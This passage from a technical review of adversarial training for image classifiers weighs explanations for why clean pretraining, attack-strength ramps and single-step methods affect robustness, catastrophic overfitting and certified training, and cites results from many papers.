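An example with made-up sizes shows why the mixture is dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 features, 27 of them appear in an image with a strength of about 0.19 each, every $w^*_j$ is +1 or −1, and each feature has one hidden unit. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the network's score is typically about 1 in size, of which the mixtures contribute only about 0.07. An attacker shifts all 10,000 features by 0.0015 each, in the direction that counts against the label. The pure parts of the 27 active units lower the score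 by only 27 × 0.0015 = 0.04 in total. But each mixture gives every feature a weight of about 0.0027 in size, so it lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.0027 × 0.0015 = 0.04, and the 27 mixtures together lower it by 1.1. That is enough to flip a typical prediction, although the change has a length of only 0.15, compared with about 1 for the image.

Gradient descent builds up the mixtures because their direction agrees with the label on average, so each clean update adds a little more of it. This would happen even if the network started with pure features. The mixtures hardly affect the network's output on clean images, so clean training doesn't push the network to remove them. Attacked images contain a large component along the mixture direction, so the mixtures raise the loss on them, and training on these images pushes the network to remove the mixtures.

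Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training after the clean phase brings robust error close to zero in about $k^{2+c}/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a small constant. Within very wide limits, this number doesn't depend on how long clean training lasted, as long as it was enough to learn the features. The number of adversarial steps multiplied by the learning rate must reach a fixed amount. This is similar to the summed learning rate that seems to explain when late starts fail. Because the theorem assumes a constant learning rate, it supports a late start only when the rate is still high enough. This fits the success of fine-tuning fully trained networks with a restored learning rate.

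The proof relies on strong assumptions: the features are independent, training images are plentiful, the learning rate is tiny and the output weights never change. Allen-Zhu and Li also raised the units' thresholds by hand instead of letting training set them. Most importantly, a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists in this setting, so removing the mixtures barely reduces clean accuracy. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the fragile features were the more accurate ones.

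Experiments on real networks only partly support the idea. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of an AlexNet and a ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training, using the cosine of the angle between them. For most units it was around 0.8 or more, while the cosine with the random starting weights was around 0.2 or less. The networks had therefore kept much of what they learned in clean training. But a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, which is not a small change. The ResNet-34's clean accuracy also fell from over 80% to a little over 65%, so adversarial training probably removed some useful information along with the mixtures.

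Feature purification explains why robust accuracy can rise so quickly after the switch, but not why a clean phase would improve the final network, since adversarial training from random weights should avoid the mixtures altogether.

### Kernel phases

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. For a network $f_\theta$ with a single output,

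$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

A small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ by roughly $-\eta\,K(x,x')$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the output on $x'$. In a linear model $f_\theta(x)=\theta\cdot x$, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is $x$, so the kernel $x\cdot x'$ never changes. In a neural network, this gradient depends on the weights, so the kernel changes as the network learns new features. If the kernel doesn't change, the network learns like a linear model with fixed features, though its weights and accuracy can still change.

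Li and colleagues compared two kernels $A$ and $B$ with the distance

$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A^{\top}B)}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

This distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the kernels, treated as long lists of numbers. On CIFAR-10, the kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, hardly changed again until the learning rate fell at epoch 100, and then kept changing until the end of training. Clean training and three kinds of adversarial training all showed these phases. The different methods converged to the same kernel in the first phase, and their kernels separated only after the learning rate fell. Li and colleagues inferred that clean training could replace adversarial training in the early epochs.

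The small distance between consecutive epochs is weak evidence that the kernel has stopped changing, and the similarity between training methods is better evidence. Small changes can accumulate over many epochs. If the kernel turned one degree per epoch in the same direction, consecutive epochs would be only 0.00015 apart, but after 60 epochs the kernel would have turned 60 degrees, a distance of 0.5.

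But two networks with the same kernel can behave very differently, because the kernel describes how a network will respond to the next update, not what it has already learned. By epoch 90, an adversarially trained network is already substantially robust, while a clean-trained one has almost no robustness. The inference therefore depends on whether later adversarial training can make up the difference. In Li and colleagues' experiments it nearly did, as starting adversarial training at epoch 90 lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about one point.

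An earlier paper seems to contradict this view of the early epochs. As Li and colleagues describe it, Loo, Hasani and colleagues found in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022) that adversarial training produces a different kernel from clean training, and does so much faster. They also found that the kernel retains some of the network's robustness. If so, early adversarial epochs would have an effect that clean epochs cannot reproduce.

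Part of the disagreement may come from which images researchers use to compute the kernel. On attacked images, Li and colleagues also saw marked differences between training methods. The distance itself may hide other differences, because it depends mostly on the kernel's largest eigenvalues, which represent its strongest directions. Li and colleagues also used the effective rank, which counts roughly how many directions matter:

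$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of eigenvalue $i$ in the total. Consider two kernels with the same 500 directions and a largest eigenvalue of 10. If the other 499 eigenvalues are 0.01 in one kernel and 0.001 in the other, the distance between them is only 0.0002, but their effective ranks are about 15 and 1.6. Li and colleagues did find a higher effective rank in adversarially trained networks before epoch 100, as Loo and colleagues had. After the learning-rate cut, clean, FGSM and PGD training all reached similar ranks, so a high rank is not a reliable sign of robustness.

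Li and colleagues also proved a theorem about how perturbations shift the kernel, and suggested that this shift could explain the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. The theorem assumes random perturbations that are independent of the image, the weights and the loss, so most of their effects cancel. A real attack depends on all three, and its changes add up, as in the linear classifier described earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions were strong. The theorem doesn't cover the three phases, so the evidence for clean early epochs comes from their experiments.

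### A bound with a weak step

Wang and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for Adversarial Evolution Training, their version of the hard switch. They treat each epoch $t$ as a round with its own data distribution $D_t$, which contains clean images at first and attacked images later. The risk $R_t(h_t)$ is the expected loss of that round's network $h_t$ on $D_t$. After $T$ rounds, they claim that with high probability

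$$R_{\text{adv}}(h_T)\le \bar R_{\text{train}}+\frac{L\,S}{T}+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss averaged over all rounds, and $S$ is the sum of the Wasserstein distances between the data distributions in consecutive rounds. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that examples in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the input, and the last term shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows.

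The derivation relies on an inequality that Wang and colleagues state without proof:

$$R_T(h_T)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t(h_t)$$

This holds when the risk falls from round to round, because the last round's risk is then below the average. It may not hold when later rounds are harder, and switching from clean to attacked images makes them much harder.

The paper's own sweep almost certainly contains a counterexample, a run whose average loss over training was lower than its final robust error. With 60 clean epochs out of 100, the final network had a robust error of 64.9%. If the loss is the error rate, then even if the network misclassified every attacked image in the 40 adversarial epochs, the clean epochs would need an average error of at least 41.5% to bring the overall average up to 64.9%. Clean training on CIFAR-10 normally gets well below that within a few epochs.

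Taken literally, the bound also implies that a longer clean phase is always better, because clean rounds have a lower loss and the data do not shift between them. If the data shift by $J$ at the switch and by $r$ between consecutive adversarial rounds, the shifts over 100 epochs add up to $99r$ with no clean phase, $J+79r$ with 20 clean epochs and $J+39r$ with 60. In the real network, however, 60 clean epochs lowered robust accuracy by five points.

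Wang and colleagues hypothesize that clean training helps by bringing clean and attacked images closer together in the network's internal features, so that the shifts matter less. This seems doubtful at the moment of the switch to adversarial training, because an attack can change nearly every prediction of a clean-trained network, so it must move the features a long way relative to the distance between classes. Their simpler explanation, that the network already has useful features and only needs to refine them, does not depend on the bound.

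### Two features per class

*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, by Zhou and Pei, combines feature purification with the multi-view hypothesis, which Allen-Zhu and Li proposed in a separate paper. Suppose each class has two features, such as a cat's ears and tail, and either is enough to recognise it. In Zhou and Pei's example, both features appear in 60% of the images, and each appears alone in 20%. A network that has learned one feature classifies 80% of the clean images correctly. Learning the other feature would fix the remaining 20% without doing harm elsewhere, so clean training encourages the network to learn it.

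Adversarial training may never learn the second feature. When the network starts to learn it, the weights contain a dense mixture that adversarial training has not yet removed, which gives the attacker a new way to fool the network on images with both features. Zhou and Pei estimate the resulting change in robust error. With the signal and mixture strengths from their example, their formula becomes

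$$\Delta R=(1-q)\big[\sigma(1-3a_1)-\sigma(2-3a_1-3a_2)\big]-\frac q2\,\sigma(1-3a_2)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $q$ is the share of images with only one feature. The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$, between 0 and 1, describe how vulnerable the two features are to attack.

With $q=0.4$, a partly purified first feature ($a_1=0.3$) and a new, vulnerable second one ($a_2=0.8$), learning the second feature raises robust error by 0.6 × (0.525 − 0.214) − 0.2 × 0.198, or about 0.15. (Zhou and Pei's calculation has an error in one exponent, but the result has the same sign.) If the second feature were as well purified as the first ($a_2=0.3$), learning it would lower robust error by 0.12. Robust error would therefore have to rise before it could fall, and gradient descent tends not to follow such a path.

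A network that starts from clean-trained weights already has both features, so it does not need to learn the second one during adversarial training. Zhou and Pei call this reducing the learning difficulty. But the formula does not show that adversarial training would keep both. If neither feature is purified yet ($a_1=a_2=0.8$), robust error is 0.89 with both and 0.84 with only one, so training could discard one.

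Zhou and Pei distinguish easier learning from correct guidance, meaning better training targets than the usual labels. A clean-trained network has probably learned both features, so its predictions on clean images could guide the adversarially trained network towards both. Earlier results with such targets conflict. A clean network's predictions helped some methods but harmed others, which used a large robust network's predictions instead.

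Zhou and Pei suggest that a clean network's predictions are good targets but can be too hard for a small network to match. They tested five methods with a clean network as the teacher. Compared with ordinary PGD training, all five had higher robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10, by 1.4 to 3.8 points, but lower robust accuracy on a ResNet-18, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern, with one exception on each network. These results support the idea that network size matters, but they do not show that the larger network succeeded by learning a second feature.

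The paper's own method starts from clean-trained weights and also divides the teacher's raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them into probabilities, which makes the targets less extreme and easier to match. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 81.6% to 83.5% and robust accuracy from 53.4% to 56.8%. The clean-trained starting weights raised each accuracy by about one percentage point, and the teacher's guidance raised each slightly more. Clean training therefore seems to help through both the starting weights and the teacher's guidance, but a network without the clean start may also have had fewer updates in total.

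The contradictions that Zhou and Pei explain concern training targets, not when adversarial training starts. If a clean phase also helped mainly by making learning easier, smaller networks should gain more from it. But in Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, delaying adversarial training raised clean accuracy on the WideResNet and lowered it on both smaller ResNets. These differences were only about a point, so they are weak evidence against the idea. The large gain on long-tailed data in *TAET* fits the idea better, if rare classes are indeed harder to learn under attack.

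### Robustness that fades during clean training

Clean training may also do more harm the longer it lasts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, studied robustness to natural corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in contrast. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and compared its internal features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the layers nearest the input, the two sets of features were most similar early in training and then became less similar, especially under severe corruption. In deeper layers, the similarity did not decline steadily.

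Yang and colleagues also froze the shallow layers at different epochs and retrained the rest of the network. When the shallow layers came from early in training, perturbing the input raised the loss less. On a ResNet-50, freezing these layers early raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them to an earlier state partway through training, then changing them only slightly, raised accuracy to 43.1%.

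However, their results do not clearly show that robustness emerges through early training. When they varied the freezing epoch from 0 to 40, freezing at epoch 0, when the shallow layers still have random weights, worked slightly better than freezing later. A simpler explanation is that clean training gradually makes these layers more fragile and that freezing them prevents this.

If the same happened with adversarial robustness, a long clean phase would leave more damage for adversarial training to repair, a reason to keep that phase short. But Yang and colleagues tested their networks on natural corruptions, and robustness to those is a poor predictor of robustness to attacks. Adversarial training can also update the shallow layers again after the switch. These results therefore suggest something to measure in future experiments, but are not direct evidence about the best epoch to start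 adversarial training.

### Memorisation

A delay could also help simply by leaving less time for adversarial training to do harm. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training tends to memorise the area around each training image instead of learning a robust rule. They construct a classifier that does exactly this:

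$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of training image } x_i\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This classifier resists every attack on the training images. On new images, it has the same clean accuracy as $f_{\text{clean}}$ and is just as easy to attack. It resembles a network with severe robust overfitting.

Li and Li assume that images of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart and that a reasonably small accurate network exists. They prove that memorisation needs only about $ND$ extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of training images and $D$ the number of values in each. For some data distributions, however, a truly robust classifier needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $D$. They also analyse a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data and prove that adversarial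 training passes through three stages and ends in memorisation.

For CIFAR-10, $ND$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. The construction shows that memorisation can take far fewer parameters than real robustness, but a real network must memorise with fewer still. The explanation fits the finding that millions of generated images prevent robust overfitting, since a network cannot easily memorise images that rarely repeat.

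### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One useful experiment would vary the length of the clean phase while keeping the adversarial phase the same. Each run could train on clean images for 10, 50 or 200 epochs, restore the learning rate, and then train adversarially for 50 epochs. If feature purification is the right explanation, final robustness should be the same in every run, provided that the clean phase was long enough to learn the features. If clean training gradually makes the shallow layers more fragile, robustness should fall as the clean phase gets longer. Earlier sweeps cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they shortened the adversarial phase whenever they lengthened the clean one.

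Researchers could test the memorisation explanation by repeating a comparison of start epochs with millions of generated images and choosing the best checkpoint from each run. If delaying adversarial training helps only by limiting memorisation, the benefit should disappear. Under the multi-view account, some gain in clean accuracy should remain, because extra images do not change the share of images that show only one feature.

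Artificial images with two features per class would allow a more specific test of the multi-view account. Under this account, the benefit of a clean phase should grow with the share of images that have only one feature, then vanish. As that share rises, a network that misses the second feature makes more mistakes, so a clean phase has more to correct. The benefit should vanish once these images are common enough for adversarial training to learn both features without a clean phase, which happens at about 76% under Zhou and Pei's formula with $a_1=0.3$ and $a_2=0.8$. None of the other explanations predicts this pattern.

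According to the kernel account, the first ten epochs matter most. Researchers could compare two runs that differ only in those epochs, with one training on clean images and the other training adversarially. Both runs would then train on clean images until epoch 90 and adversarially afterwards. If both kinds of early training lead to the same kernel, as Li and colleagues found, the finished networks should be equally robust. If adversarial training leads to a different and more robust kernel, as Loo and colleagues reportedly found, the run that starts with it could end up more robust.

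Measuring the kernel just before and after the switch to adversarial training would also help. Robust accuracy rises sharply when adversarial training begins, even if the learning rate has not yet fallen. If the kernel barely changes during this rise, the features from clean training are already good enough to support robustness. If it changes sharply, the kernel may have stopped changing in earlier experiments only because the network kept seeing the same kind of data.

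## Raising the attack strength gradually

A ramp introduces the attack over several epochs instead of all at once. The trainer can raise the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps, the weight of the adversarial loss, or the number of times training reuses each batch.

Ramping up the attack budget, the weight on the adversarial loss, and the number of attack steps have different effects. The linear classifier described earlier gave its example input a score of 0.3, which an attack with a budget of 0.05 lowered to −0.1. An attack with half that budget lowers the score only to 0.1, so the classifier is still right. Halving the weight on the adversarial loss instead leaves the attacked score at −0.1 and changes only the size of the resulting update. Extra attack steps would change nothing here, since they matter only in a deep network.

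### Adding attack steps

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, argued that a strong attack from the start makes a network overfit to that attack. They divided training into lessons, numbered from zero. Lesson $l$ uses PGD with $l$ steps, so lesson 0 is clean training. Each lesson repeats the following cycle:

1. Train for one epoch on examples from $l$-step PGD.
2. Attack held-out images with every version of PGD from zero to $l$ steps, and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly every time.
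3. If this accuracy has not improved for ten epochs, restore the best weights and move to lesson $l+1$.

The step size is $\epsilon/l$, so even the single step of lesson 1 can use the whole budget. Later lessons aim the attack better without increasing its maximum size.

With a maximum of seven steps, there are eight lessons. Each lasts at least 11 epochs, one to set a best accuracy and ten without improvement. If all lessons are equally long, a batch needs an average of 4.5 forward and backward passes, 44% fewer than the eight needed for seven-step PGD throughout, not counting the attacks on held-out images.

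Cai and colleagues found that this basic curriculum shortened training considerably but did not make the network more robust. They attributed this to forgetting, in which the network loses its resistance to weaker attacks as the training attack grows stronger. To prevent it, they filled each batch in lesson $l$ with equal shares of examples from PGD with 0, 1, …, $l$ steps. Zero steps leaves an example clean, so an eighth of every batch in lesson 7 is clean.

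They also rounded every pixel value to 4 bits at test time. This puts the levels about 16/255 apart, so an attack with a budget of 8/255 can usually move a pixel to only one other level. With both additions, they reported 69.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.7% on SVHN, compared with 46.2% and 40.4% for ordinary PGD training.

Those numbers are hard to accept. The CIFAR-10 result is higher than the 67.3% that a much later network reached under AutoAttack after training on 20 million generated images. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can make a gradient-based attack fail without making the network robust. Cai and colleagues noted that other researchers had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence. In the comparison from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* described earlier, the curriculum made the network hardly more robust than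 ordinary PGD training did, which agrees with what Cai and colleagues found for the basic version.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out that both the curriculum and the convergence-based schedule in that later comparison need hand-tuned timing. Its alternative, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack on each image soon after the network misclassifies it. As the network becomes more robust, fooling it takes more steps, so the attack strengthens without a preset schedule.

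Pang and colleagues tested this method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They let the attack run for a few extra steps after the first misclassification, and raised that number by one at epoch 40 and again at epoch 70. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.5%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 points under AutoAttack, from 48.5% to 46.6%. With PGD alone, the method would have seemed to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. Raising the number later, at epochs 60 and 100, reduced AutoAttack accuracy by 2.6 points. Some of the loss may not be due to timing, because the attack still stops early at the end of training.

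### A budget ramp, epoch by epoch

A linear budget ramp needs only one new setting, its length $R$ in epochs. For a final budget $\epsilon$ and $K$ attack steps, the procedure is:

1. At the start of epoch $t$, set $\epsilon_t=\epsilon\,\min(1,\,t/R)$.
2. Attack each image with $K$ PGD steps of size $\alpha_t$, keeping the total change within $\pm\epsilon_t$.
3. Update the weights on the attacked batch, and repeat until the epoch ends.

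The table gives the values for $\epsilon=8/255$, $R=10$ and $\alpha_t=\epsilon_t/4$. The last column shows the worst-case shift in the score of a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01.

| Epoch | Budget (× 1/255) | Step size (× 1/255) | Score shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.87 |
| 10 onwards | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.96 |

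Scaling the step size with the budget makes sense because a fixed step of 2/255 would be wider than the whole permitted range at epoch 1. Every step would move each pixel value to one edge of its range, so ten steps would be little better than one.

Pang and colleagues tried linear ramps of three lengths on their ResNet-18, which they trained for 110 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105.

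| Ramp length | Clean accuracy (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 |
| 15 epochs | 82.75 | 53.27 | 48.17 |
| 20 epochs | 82.78 | 53.62 | 48.48 |

No result differs from the baseline by more than 0.34 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Ramping the learning rate instead of the budget made about as little difference. Pang and colleagues compared each run's best checkpoint, so these figures would not show any effect of the ramp on robust overfitting later in training.

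The lack of an effect is unsurprising. Over a 20-epoch ramp, the budget averages about half its final value, so the ramp reduces the total attack strength about as much as ten clean epochs would. The epochs at full strength still account for 80% of the summed learning rate. In the *Ignition Phase* sweep, ten clean epochs out of 100 changed robust accuracy by only 0.3 points.

A ramp should matter more when the full attack keeps the network from learning the task at all, as happened to the very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. Large budgets can cause the same difficulty. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *MMA Training*, found that raising the budget linearly improved PGD training only when the final budget was large. Vision transformers also seem to benefit. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) included a budget ramp in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision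 Transformers*, together with lighter image augmentation and a stronger penalty on large weights. A ResNet-18 at 8/255 learns well without help, which leaves a ramp little to improve. (Epsilon-Scheduling applies a budget ramp to the fine-tuning of pretrained networks.)

### Reusing each batch more often

One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the input. "Free" adversarial training repeats each batch $r$ times and uses every pass both to update the weights and to adjust the perturbation for the next pass, so no pass is used only for the attack.

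The attack has no effect on the first pass, so with $r=1$ the method is clean training apart from some random noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, strengthened the attack gradually by starting at $r=1$ and raising $r$ during training. They compared three rules for when to raise it.

The simplest schedule starts with $r=1$ and raises it by one every three epochs. A 12-epoch run makes 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30 passes through the training set, while ten epochs with a fixed $r$ take 40 passes at $r=4$ and 80 at $r=8$. Another schedule raises $r$ whenever training accuracy exceeds 40%, but Wang and colleagues had to lower this threshold to 20% by hand for CIFAR-100.

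The third rule sets its own threshold, using the size of the input gradients summed over the training set:

$$l_X=\sum_{x}\|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'),y)\|_1$$

where $x'$ is the attacked version of $x$. After one epoch at $r=1$, training moves to $r=2$ and sets the threshold to $\gamma\,l_X$, with $\gamma$ at or just above 1. Whenever a later epoch's sum exceeds the threshold, $r$ rises by one and the threshold becomes $\gamma$ times the new sum. Suppose $\gamma=1.01$ and the second epoch's sum is 100, which gives a threshold of 101. A sum of 98 in the next epoch changes nothing, but a sum of 103 in the one after raises $r$ to 3 and the threshold to about 104.

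The reasoning is that a small gradient means the attack has nearly reached a local maximum of the loss, so the attack should be improved when the gradient grows. But FOSC, the convergence measure described earlier, can be zero even where the gradient is large, so a rising $l_X$ may mean only that the network has become more sensitive to its input.

Wang and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 10 to 12 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell.

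| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ rises every three epochs | 80.1 | 42.9 | 5.8 |
| $r$ rises with the gradient | 79.9 | 43.4 | 6.0 |
| $r=4$ throughout | 78.5 | 44.0 | 7.8 |
| $r=8$ throughout | 74.6 | 44.1 | 15.7 |
| Seven-step PGD | 70.9 | 43.2 | 15.1 |
| FGSM with a random start | 78.5 | 43.9 | 5.6 |

The ramps saved about a quarter of the time compared with $r=4$ throughout and gained around 1.5 points of clean accuracy, but lost 0.6 to 1.0 points of robust accuracy. FGSM with a random start was as fast as the ramps and slightly more robust than either. The comparison with PGD is less informative because ten epochs are too few for PGD training. Wong and colleagues used similar speed-ups but a longer run, and got 82.5% clean and 50.7% robust accuracy from seven-step PGD training in 69 minutes on their hardware.

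In 50-epoch runs, Wang and colleagues also used the gradient rule to raise the number of PGD steps. Compared with using seven steps throughout, this raised clean accuracy from 80.1% to 80.8% and accuracy under 100-step PGD from 49.0% to 49.1%, and it cut training time by 9%. This is close to a direct test of raising the number of steps gradually, except that the attack also used a larger step size, 10/255 instead of 2/255.

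The same rule worked badly with MART, a form of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images. Clean accuracy rose from 75.6% to 83.6%, but accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. The run took 52 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for single-step training over the same number of epochs, so the attack probably used only one or two steps for most of the run. An automatic ramp, like an automatic switch, needs a deadline for the attack to reach full strength.

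### How catastrophic overfitting arises

Single-step attacks are cheap enough to make most of these savings unnecessary, but they can lead to catastrophic overfitting. A made-up curve shows how. Suppose an attack moves an image in a fixed direction, $s$ is the fraction of the budget it uses, and the network is correct whenever the score

$$m(s)=1-7.2\,s+8\,s^2$$

is positive. The clean image, at $s=0$, has a score of 1, and the score falls steeply from there, so the gradient points the attack in this direction. FGSM jumps straight to $s=1$, where the score is 1.8, better than before the attack. Halfway there the score is −0.6, a clear misclassification. PGD finds the error, since after a quarter of the distance the score is already −0.3.

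Training with FGSM lowers the loss only at $s=1$. An update that bends the curve upwards near $s=1$ reduces the training loss, even if the middle gets worse. The network can therefore become nearly perfect against FGSM while losing all robustness to PGD.

Wong and colleagues found that the collapse depended on where the single step starts and how long it is. All their runs in the table used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255.

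| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

In both failed runs, the attack changed every pixel value by the full budget. A step of 8/255 from zero does this, and so does a step of 16/255 from any permitted starting point. With a random start and a step of 8/255, only about half the values change by the full budget, and the average change is 6/255. With a step of 10/255, about 63% do, and the average is 6.9/255. The successful runs therefore also trained on changes smaller than the full budget, which is where the error in the made-up curve lies.

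*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) examined which layers catastrophic overfitting affects by adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measuring the change in loss. The earlier layers were the most prone to distortion. The paper attributes catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that the network comes to rely on for its decisions. It proposes perturbing the weights during training, by an amount that depends on the layer, to prevent these shortcuts from forming.

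### Whether a ramp prevents the collapse

A budget ramp should delay the collapse of single-step training but not prevent it. Within a small budget the gradient changes little, so one step is nearly as good as many. On the curve above, a ramp at half its final budget would also put the single step at $s=0.5$, where the error is. But the ramp passes through each intermediate budget only once. After it ends, FGSM from a zero start again trains only at the edge of the budget, so the curve can still bend later.

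The timing of known collapses supports this, though only indirectly. The FGSM run in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* collapsed between epochs 20 and 21. Wang and colleagues used a random start, a step of 12/255 and a constant learning rate, and saw a collapse at epoch 23. A ramp over the first ten epochs would have ended well before either collapse.

Even the random start may only postpone the collapse. It prevented collapse in the short runs of Wong and colleagues, but *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) reports that it failed in 200-epoch runs with the step schedule of Rice and colleagues. Training finished with 91.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy in all three repetitions.

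That paper's remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, that discourages "abnormal" adversarial examples. The loss on these examples goes down after the attack instead of up, as at $s=1$ in the made-up curve. In the 200-epoch runs, the regulariser's strength rises evenly from 0% to 100% over the first 20 epochs. This warm-up changes only the regulariser, not the attack strength. The table also includes N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds more random noise.

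| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, no regulariser | 91.21 | 0.00 |
| Random start, regulariser with warm-up | 85.69 | 36.05 |
| N-FGSM, no regulariser | 83.25 | 36.98 |
| N-FGSM, regulariser with warm-up | 83.23 | 37.38 |

With the random start, robust accuracy collapsed completely without the regulariser and its warm-up, and reached 36% with them. With N-FGSM, which did not collapse even without them, they added 0.4 points, about one standard deviation. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the warm-up, because that would require a run with the regulariser at full strength from the first epoch. The regulariser is more likely than the warm-up to be the source of lasting protection, since it stays at full strength for the remaining 180 epochs.

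One could test a budget ramp directly by running single-step training for 200 epochs with and without the ramp, using several random seeds, and recording whether and when each run collapses. If the ramp only delays collapse, runs with it should collapse later but about as often.

A trainer who uses single-step attacks should monitor for the collapse in either case. Wang and colleagues noticed that their gradient sum $l_X$ rises sharply when it happens, so they stopped training when $l_X$ accelerated sharply. Over five runs, this method stopped training at epoch 19 on average, with 41.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Checking a saved batch with PGD, as Wong and colleagues had suggested, stopped it at epoch 23, with 40.5% accuracy. The gradient method needs no extra attack, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower, probably because training ended sooner.

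### Why certified training needs a ramp

Certified training aims for a proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's prediction. PGD cannot supply one, because the loss it finds is only a lower limit on the worst case. Certified training instead minimises an upper limit that a program can calculate:

$$L_{\text{PGD}}\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\;\le\;L_{\text{certified}}$$

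The usual calculation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It tracks a range for every value in the network, with a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns them into

$$\mu_k=W\mu_{k-1}+b,\qquad r_k=|W|\,r_{k-1}$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The resulting range always contains every possible value, but it can be far too wide, because IBP ignores how values depend on one another. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that lies between −0.03 and 0.03, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always zero, but IBP gives a range from −0.06 to 0.06.

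In a network with random weights, this error multiplies from layer to layer. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs, the weights have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/100}$, a common choice, and the activation function between layers halves the radius on average. A budget of 8/255 (0.031) becomes a radius of about 0.35 after the first layer, 2.0 after the second and 11 after the third, while the actual values are around 1 in size. At the start of training, the upper limit therefore allows for almost any output, and the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the weights until the network gives nearly the same answer for every image.

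A ramp starts with a budget of zero, where every range is a single point and the upper limit equals the clean loss. The network can therefore learn the classes first and then keep the ranges narrow as the budget grows. Another option is to use tighter bounds, but networks trained on them consistently do worse than networks trained with IBP. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

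Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used these schedules, which they took from a standard library for certified training:

| Dataset and budget | Epochs at zero budget | Ramp | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3 | 1 | 20 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1 | 80 | 160 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 120 | 240 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1 | 80 | 160 |

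For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ramp takes up half the run, while Pang and colleagues' longest ramp takes up less than a fifth. Training then continues at the full budget for 119 epochs, 79 of them before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 200.

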